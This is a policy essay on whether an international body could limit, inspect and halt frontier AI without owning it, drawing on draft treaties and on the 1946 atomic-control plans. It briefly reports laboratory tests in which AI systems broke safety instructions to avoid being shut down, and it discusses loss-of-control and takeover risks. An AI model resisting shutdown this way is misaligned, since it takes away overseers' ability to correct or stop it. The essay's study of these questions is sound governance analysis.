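# Can an International Body Set Rules for Frontier AI Without Owning or Using It? The Positions and the Record of the League of Nations and the United Nations

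## What it means to regulate AI without owning or using it

International regulation of frontier AI tries to limit the most capable AI systems in every country where someone could build them. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and also the work of training them, so what the term covers changes from year to year. One proposal would create an international body that could write rules, inspect laboratories and order work to stop, but would be forbidden to build, own or use frontier AI itself. Whether such a body could work depends partly on the technology and largely on how states behave towards international organisations. Evidence of that behaviour goes back to the founding of the League of Nations in 1920.

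As of December 2026, no international body can halt a frontier training run worldwide. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, as saying that only a few companies and their home governments have their hands on "the brakes". The question became urgent that year because AI developers also began to call for a slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and his counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to produce a framework within a year for managing AI risks.

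### Frontier AI and how to measure it

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer. To make one, developers feed very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple computing units, and each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Developers call those strengths "weights". The finished weights are a computer file that anyone who has it can copy.

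Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A host state is a country where developers train frontier AI or keep the chips for it. Any international limit has to bind the host states to reach the developers of frontier AI.

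Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and training takes an enormous number of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total used in training as a key determinant of what a large model can do. A compute threshold is an amount above which a developer must report a training run, get a licence for it, or abandon it.

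*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already passed the upper threshold, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

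A regulator might be able to enforce thresholds like these because a large training run needs either many chips or many years. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might get half of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need 2 × 10^9 seconds, about 63 years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand chips would need a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. That many chips would pass the lower threshold in about two weeks but take about four years to reach the upper one.

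Still, a compute threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than the capabilities that cause concern. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a threshold that nobody revises lets through steadily more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing at the time of use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute figure. But nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. A regulator that wants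 to stop a run in advance therefore has to rely on compute or a very similar measure.

### Why the risks cross borders

Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already misuse general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. They also report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developer, the attacker and the victim can be in three different countries. If a developer publishes a model's weights for download, no government can recall them.

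Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026, however, the United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, will follow their instructions. It pointed to laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The concern is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Scher and colleagues think that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would plausibly lead to human extinction. If they are right, such a system would endanger people in every country, wherever it was built.

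The UN panel warns that if only a few companies and countries hold the most capable AI, authoritarians could find it easier to take control and democracies could find it harder to hold the powerful to account. Most of the people affected have no vote in those countries. The risk of concentrated power also complicates the argument for a strong international body, because a halt could preserve the present leaders' lead, and a body that owned the most powerful AI would itself concentrate power.

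National law can deal with part of this. Ho and colleagues describe its limits: people can use AI products from across a border, accidents and misuse spread, and governments hesitate to burden their own industry while rivals press ahead. On the last point, Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. These are guesses from late 2025, but the argument holds even if they are well off.

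### Five powers, and the one that a stop-only regulator lacks

"Regulating AI" can mean very different things, and proposals for an international body often combine them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new bodies, from scientific panels to agencies that could shut projects down. The table separates five powers and lists examples from other fields alongside AI proposals, most of which come from that review. In the table, ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.

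| Power | What the body may do | Example outside AI | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Decide what developers may train or release | ICAO's standards for civil aviation | Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Inspecting | Visit sites, read records, test systems | IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go to weapons | Sam Altman and co-authors' authority to inspect systems and require audits |
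| Ordering a halt | Refuse permission for a training run, or end one in progress | A national nuclear regulator suspending a licence | The campaign group PauseAI's agency to approve large training runs |
| Punishing | Make disobedience costly | UN Security Council sanctions | Robert Trager and co-authors' trade barriers against uncertified countries |
| Operating | Build, own or run the technology | CERN, the European physics laboratory, running its accelerators | Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative |

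A stop-only regulator is a body that may set limits, inspect and order a halt, but must not build, own or use frontier AI. The term covers bodies with or without the power to punish. A body that owns or runs the technology it governs is an operator.

An international body can have full legal authority to forbid a training run but no means of punishing a developer that ignores the order. To narrow that gap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets out a "Compute Pause Button", which could include hardware mechanisms that keep large clusters from exceeding a threshold without authorisation. With these mechanisms, a halt would depend less on the developer's obedience, but someone would still have to install them in the host state's data centres.

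Inspecting a model also has to be distinguished from operating it, because an inspector can hardly judge a model without running it. Testing a developer's model on the developer's premises, only to check compliance, is best treated as inspection, while keeping a copy or using the model for the body's own business is best treated as use. Existing organisations do not always keep these roles separate. Ho and colleagues list the IAEA among the precedents for a standard-setting and monitoring body, and its nuclear fuel bank among the precedents for bodies that hold dangerous technology.

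The nearest familiar comparison is a national nuclear regulator. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to keep its regulator effectively separate from any body concerned with "the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy" (IFRC, 2020). The convention's tools for regulation are licences, a ban on running an installation without one, inspections, and the suspension or withdrawal of a licence (CyLaw). A nuclear regulator can therefore close a power station that it is not allowed to own. Guterres appealed to the same tradition on 24 November 2026, when he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

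The comparison works within a country but is weaker internationally. UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO the UN aviation agency* states that ICAO is not a global regulator and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route. Governments do those things. ICAO points out that, under Article 1 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. In the table's terms, ICAO sets standards and does some auditing, while states keep the power to halt. A stop-only regulator for AI would need states to hand over at least part of that power.

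### Where an international body gets its authority

A national regulator has a legislature behind it, and courts and police if a company refuses to comply. An international body depends on the consent of states. States sign a treaty and then ratify it, each confirming its signature through its own constitutional procedure. Some sign without ratifying. In April 2024, the IAEA (2024) counted 95 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and six states that had signed but not ratified it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a host state that stayed out of an AI treaty could train whatever it liked without breaking that treaty. The main exception is the UN Security Council, whose binding decisions states agree to carry out when they join the UN.

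States can often leave a treaty, too. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give the other members three months to react. After that, a state with its data centres intact could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP on a thousand chips within a month.

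Nor does the body usually have any force of its own. Its inspectors go in because the state lets them in, and if the state stops doing so they can report the refusal and little more. What follows depends on other governments, and on how those governments take decisions. Three terms from that machinery recur in the history of the League and the UN:

- Under a unanimity rule, a decision needs the consent of every member voting.
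- A veto is the power of one member to block a decision alone, and in the Security Council it belongs to the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- Referral is the step by which an inspecting body passes a finding of violation to a political body that can act on it.

A regulator could therefore detect a forbidden training run and refer it to the Security Council the same day, and the host state could still veto the response. The two countries with most of the world's AI computing power both have a veto there.

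### Four positions

Supporters of a stop-only regulator want an international body that can limit, inspect and halt frontier AI but is barred from owning or using it, so that the body doesn't become a danger itself. Supporters of joint ownership want states to build or hold the most powerful AI together, because they think a body that controls the technology would not have to police everyone else who has it. A third group would rely on agreements among the key powers, without a central regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, comes close to this position, arguing that AI is too varied and geopolitics too complicated for any one global body. Opponents of all three reject any international power to limit AI development and would leave the decision to national governments and companies.

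Actual proposals can fall into more than one of these categories. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification, as a stop-only regulator would. But it places that body under an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and it supports each of them in checking on the other independently.

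## The case for a body that can stop AI development but not take part in it

The case for a stop-only regulator rests on two claims. The first is that a race to build ever more capable AI is dangerous and no developer or country can get out of it alone, so somebody has to be able to stop everyone at once. The second is that an international body that ran the best AI would hold more power than any company or government does now. On this view, governments should give the body the power to stop frontier AI but not to use it. Campaigners and researchers defend parts of this argument more often than they defend all of it.

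### Why separate stopping from using

Estimates of the danger are opinions, but some of the more pessimistic ones come from people who build the technology. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's prediction of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". They also cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

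The argument doesn't depend on a precise figure, because governments require far smaller risks in other industries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a US regulatory goal of keeping a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, a reactor would have about a 0.6% chance of core damage over 60 years. A 10% risk is roughly 17 times larger, and core damage would not cause human extinction. Anyone who thinks the chance of an AI disaster is close to zero will reject the argument here.

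Competition adds to the risk because careful developers lose time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team building a safe and controllable system can lose out to a team that releases one without those qualities. Governments face the same pressure when they write national laws. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, they all keep going even if they would all rather stop.

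A country that pauses alone gains only the time its rivals need to catch up, so each country has to be able to see that the others have slowed down too. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under their plan, companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly and show outsiders everything except the model weights.

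The argument for keeping an international body away from the technology starts from the power a controllable superintelligence would give its owner. Scher and colleagues think this power might be unrivalled, whether economic, military or technological, and that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it. They have private companies in mind, but the director-general and small council of an international body that owned a superintelligence would be in much the same position.

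An international operator might even be harder to restrain than a company, because the treaty that created it would also close down its competitors. Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals of this kind. Tolga Bilge's proposal would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal would reserve training above 10^24 FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental tasks). If one faction captured such a laboratory, nobody else would have a comparable system to oppose it with. The laboratory's managers would also have to decide whether their own project was safe enough to continue, while their budgets and careers depended on the answer. Countries separate their nuclear regulators from their nuclear industries to avoid the same conflict of interest.

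Barring the body from using AI limits how much harm its failures can do. If a stop-only regulator wrongly halts development, people go without medicines, software and income until someone reverses the decision. If it fails to halt development that it should, the current race continues. A state might also capture the body and use it to halt its rivals' AI development while continuing its own. That would be a serious abuse, but the state would still have to build powerful AI itself, whereas anyone who captured a body that operated such AI would already have it.

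This argument depends mainly on the fear of concentrated power. People who want joint ownership, or a deal between the great powers, also believe that the race is dangerous and that nobody can leave it unilaterally. Only the fear of what an operator might become explains why the body should not own or use the technology itself. If governments could reliably control a laboratory they owned together, most of the reason for this ban would disappear.

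The argument also assumes that a regulator can understand frontier AI well enough without building any, which is less certain. Trager and colleagues think an international standard-setter would do its job best if it knew all the science behind the leading models, but that this knowledge would make it a channel for leaks. Their partial solution is for the regulator to estimate how efficient training has become from the amount of compute developers used and the resulting models' test scores, without seeing the algorithms. Recruitment is a further problem. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Wasil and co-authors that a joint research project could help an international body attract technical talent. A stop-only regulator would have to recruit without offering the chance to build anything.

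### MIRI's draft: a halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed design is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, condenses the agreement's fifteen articles. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else do so on its territory. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, so members would also give up work that brought it materially closer. An unauthorised training run over the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove what the developer intended.

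The treaty text sets the initial limits. A Coalition Technical Body, under a director-general, would propose changes as the technology advanced. In an emergency, the director-general could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could block approval.

The draft sets thresholds for new models and also limits further training of existing ones to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could no longer stop people from using the published models, but it might prevent large improvements to them.

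The agreement would restrict research as well as computing, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, home computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous systems. Members would therefore ban or monitor work on better general training methods, on training spread across many unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. National agencies would punish offenders, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

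Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it necessary here. The restrictions may be the hardest part of the draft to win support for, since they would limit what scientists may teach and publish.

Members would first have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared buildings, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. If the Executive Council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence effort, with access to everything the technical body learned. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

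A training run could meet a halt in several ways:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal from the start, apart from exceptions that the technical body might grant for uses such as medicine.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.
- If monitoring turned up worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could pause a run already under way.

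The rule on approvals would give Washington and Beijing a veto over every medium-sized training run in every member country, including each other's.

Member states would punish violations in steps. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the government to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, states would first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

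The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, under an interpretation that allows pre-emptive action. A state that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Countries that never joined could face the same actions.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. This would prevent it from leaving quickly with its clusters intact, but only if its government cooperated.

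The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), general agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds with caution. Scher and colleagues would keep the international body out of AI development during the halt, but they leave open who would build and own that project and what the body's role would be afterwards.

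### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization modeled on the way governments already regulate aviation and shipping. It would certify countries and leave national regulators to police companies. They exclude military and intelligence systems because they expect arms control to be slower and harder.

The organisation would write minimum standards together with national regulators. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. One version would require licences for training models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away any firm or project without a licence. International auditors would check the national regulators, which would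 check the firms. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for it.

Only a national regulator could halt a training run, by refusing or withdrawing a licence. The organisation's strongest sanction would be to deny a country a certificate. Other governments would then refuse to import products made with that country's AI, and could refuse to sell it AI chips. Similarly, American aviation regulators can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if they find that the country falls short of ICAO's standards.

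Trager and colleagues also suggest a way to keep governments from shirking enforcement. A government that punishes a violator loses trade and goodwill, so each would rather leave it to others. If a country had to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate, punishment would follow automatically, and anyone who wanted to avoid it would have to organise a change in the rules. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects but that treaties tied to trade do better.

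Trager and colleagues argue against copying the IAEA model, which would put international inspectors in the laboratories and refer violations to the Security Council. They say that referral is slow and highly political, and that inspectors inside the most advanced firms would probably spread what they learned. With a national regulator, a company's secrets stay in its own country.

The scheme would work well for risks that governments already want to control, and for smaller countries that need foreign chips and customers. It would work less well against a great power racing to build superintelligence. Trade penalties come after the violation, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept them. It might also move the work to the military, where the rules don't apply. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow,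 and the system of automatic penalties could collapse.

### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. The auditors would be AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries had set up such institutes or similar bodies, and the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

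A network of these institutes would choose a compute threshold and revise it as needed. They would test each model above the threshold during its development, at intervals they chose and with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the proposal describes membership by both the United States and China as necessary for it to work.

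This would sacrifice much less than MIRI's halt, since it stops only the models that look dangerous. But it depends entirely on the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues admit are poor. Small changes in how a tester words a question can alter the result a lot, and nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a model might do. The British institute has said that its own tests can't certify a system as safe.

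Tests are also better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. The researcher Luca Righetti argues, in work they cite, that a model that can't answer questions about biological weapons probably can't help anyone make one, but a model that answers them well may still be no real help to a novice in a laboratory. A government under pressure from a favoured domestic company could therefore always say that a worrying result proved nothing.

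Scholefield and colleagues address part of this difficulty by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would have to convince the institutes that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, and the institutes could demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence of the kind that other high-risk industries have to produce. This helps when the tests are inconclusive, but not when the institutes disagree. Each institute belongs to a government, and Scholefield and colleagues do not say what happens if the American institute clears an American model that the Chinese institute wants to pause.

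On ownership, this design comes closest to a stop-only rule. Some other treaty proposals exempt an international laboratory from their limits, but Scholefield and colleagues expressly decline to do so. An international research institute would have to pass the same audits as everyone else before training above the threshold.

| | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
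|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets limits | The treaty text; later the technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The international organisation, with national regulators | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Who inspects | The technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, intelligence services | The organisation audits countries; national regulators audit firms | The institutes test models; private auditors check security and management |
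| Who orders a halt | Nobody needs to above 10^24 FLOP; below that, the technical body or either inspecting country | National regulators, through licences | The institutes, if they find the risk unacceptable |
| Who enforces | Member states, up to military force | Member states, through import and export rules | Member states |
| Military AI | Included | Excluded | Ideally included |
| International AI laboratory | None during the halt; a monitored project might follow | None proposed | No exemption from the limits |

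### A body that cannot enforce its own orders

In all three designs, member states enforce the rules. Critics can fairly object that this leaves the international body with too little power to make states comply. The problem is clearest in MIRI's draft because its rules are the strictest. The technical body can order a pause, but it has no police and no control over the electricity supply. If a host state ignores the order, the matter goes to the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus.

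If the host state were China or the United States, it could block a challenge inspection of its own site, a finding against itself and a call for sanctions. The other country could still act alone, since the draft lets any member take Protective Actions without asking the council first. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could also block a finding against itself. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would depend on the threat of retaliation, which existed before the treaty.

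An earlier MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have created a stronger body, the International Superintelligence Agency. Its fifteen-member council would have made most decisions by majority vote, and could have ordered an inspection in the United States or China over the host's objection. The later draft deliberately omits this power. Scher and colleagues write that it centralises only the functions "which must be centralized", and they expect the two leading powers to insist on using their own people to check each other.

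They answer the charge of weakness by arguing that states would have their own reasons to enforce the treaty. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, every government already has a motive to look for secret projects and stop them, and doesn't need an international body to compel it. The treaty is meant to give governments enough information to trust one another and to set out agreed steps short of war. MIRI adds that frightened governments might attack a rival's data centres with or without a treaty. Scher and colleagues think that writing the threat of attack into the treaty makes it more likely to deter, and allows limits to be set on such attacks.

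This reply is convincing if governments believe that a superintelligence would kill their own people, since they would then have little to gain from cheating. But a country that thinks it could control one has a great deal to gain, and Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The precedents they cite for forcible action are all attacks by a strong state or alliance on a much weaker country: the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

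A stronger body would not obviously be better, though. To force the United States or China to switch off a data centre, an international agency would need weapons or technology superior to theirs. It would then be the concentration of power that a stop-only regulator is meant to avoid. Such a regulator will therefore be somewhat weak at enforcement, and its supporters would do better to accept this than to promise an agency that can compel a superpower.

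Hardware controls are one possible solution. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, and moving important data centres to third countries. With measures like these, a government that broke the agreement would lose its computing power without being attacked. The draft leaves them out and keeps to "minimal deterrence". If the technology proved reliable, including it would answer the objection better than anything now in the text.

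### How much support there is

Many more people want limits on AI than have endorsed any of these designs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement against building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Fortune, 2025). In polling that accompanied the statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. These figures deserve some caution because they come from the campaign's own polling, and they do not measure support for an international body.

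The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' examples include AI control over nuclear launches, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission, and systems that people can't shut down. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu.

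Under the campaign's proposal, national governments would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body similar to the IAEA would verify compliance. That body could carry out inspections, but the organisers do not propose letting it order a halt. In late November 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, Guterres was asking governments for a framework within another year.

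Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall served on the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an independent international agency that would gather evidence, support common safety tests, help governments build regulators and share information about serious risks. It would not license every model, and they do not list the power to stop one among its functions. They would begin with a coalition of willing countries so that the United States and China could not hold up the whole process. Such an agency would be easier to found, but it might at first have no authority in the two countries where companies build most frontier AI.

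Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, supports an outright ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But in 2023 he helped propose the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have trained frontier AI itself while everyone else stopped. So someone can support an international ban without wanting the international body to stay out of AI development.

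## The case for joint international ownership, from the atomic plans of 1946 to AI

Joint ownership appeals to people who think an international body without its own AI would fall behind the developers it inspects and leave countries racing one another. Advisers to the American government made the fullest argument for joint ownership within a year of Hiroshima, writing about atomic energy.

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work in about seven weeks. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, chaired the group. Its best-known member was Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

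### Why the consultants rejected inspection on its own

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that the plan most people then had in mind held "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". Under that plan, countries would promise not to make atomic bombs but would run their own atomic industries, and international inspectors would check on them.

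The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was that it left national rivalry in place. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so civilian and military work look alike through most of their stages. An inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what the owners intended to do with the product. Each government would know that its rivals could convert their plants to weapons work, and the consultants thought this fear would push even governments that had signed in good faith towards secret programmes.

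They also doubted that the agency could hire the people it needed. One large plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to track scientists, and probably students, as well as instruments and accounts. The consultants thought that able people wouldn't want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. The consultants also expected Americans to resent foreigners with special privileges questioning them about their work as much as people anywhere else would.

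Inspectors also can't search effectively for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but smaller plants were physically possible, and whoever found a way to build one could hide it. An agency that only policed other people's work would soon be out of date. It had to be "at least as inventive" as anyone trying to evade it, and the consultants believed this required the agency to do its own research and development.

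The argument about knowledge applies well to AI, where better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The argument about rivalry is a serious problem for a treaty that lets companies keep developing frontier AI until a test result looks bad. It has less force against a flat ban on training above a compute threshold, because the training run itself would be the violation.

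### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would carry out every "intrinsically dangerous" activity itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium. Only the Authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb.

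Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical and scientific work with radioactive materials and some power generation. The Authority would lease them "denatured" reactor fuel, which nobody could readily make into a bomb without first building a complex plant to purify it. If atomic power came into large-scale use, about half of it would come from the Authority's own reactors.

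This arrangement would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owners said it was for. Inspectors would not have to follow the ore to see where it went, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical help and would notice anything odd. For suspicious sites elsewhere, the consultants suggested that the Authority present its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in.

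The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, rather than rely on the Authority to defend its plants against the host country. A government that seized the plants on its own territory would gain little, because other governments would have similar plants within reach.

Much of the gain in this scheme comes from the ban on everyone else, and would exist even if the Authority owned nothing. The treaty Scher and colleagues drafted gets a similar effect by outlawing almost all training above 10^24 FLOP. Ownership adds expertise, better recruits, and a supply of the benefits that a ban would otherwise deny people. Those benefits mattered a good deal to the consultants, who thought that trying to outlaw all work on atomic energy would fail and would waste the chance of new medical treatments and electricity.

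### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the Authority but gives it "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, rather than ownership in every case. Baruch's main change was to have the treaty set penalties for owning a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their vetoes to escape these penalties.

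Baruch's reason was that a country could build a bomb much faster by seizing an Authority plant. He estimated that it might then need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system and its punishments were working.

The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan. They treated the seizure of a plant as a warning to other countries, which could then respond alone or together.

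Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the ban come first. His draft treaty, from a Soviet collection of disarmament documents on the Marxists Internet Archive, would have prohibited making or using atomic weapons. It gave countries three months to destroy any they had, though only the United States had any, and six months to pass laws punishing violators. It provided for no international inspectors. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose any sanctions.

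The commission approved the principles of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko by then accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but still refused to give up the veto over punishment.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an inspection plan that would have left every mine and plant in national hands. The fullest account is *A forerunner of the NPT?* by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation. It describes an International Control Commission that would have inspected mines and plants periodically, investigated suspected violations, and recommended action to the Security Council.

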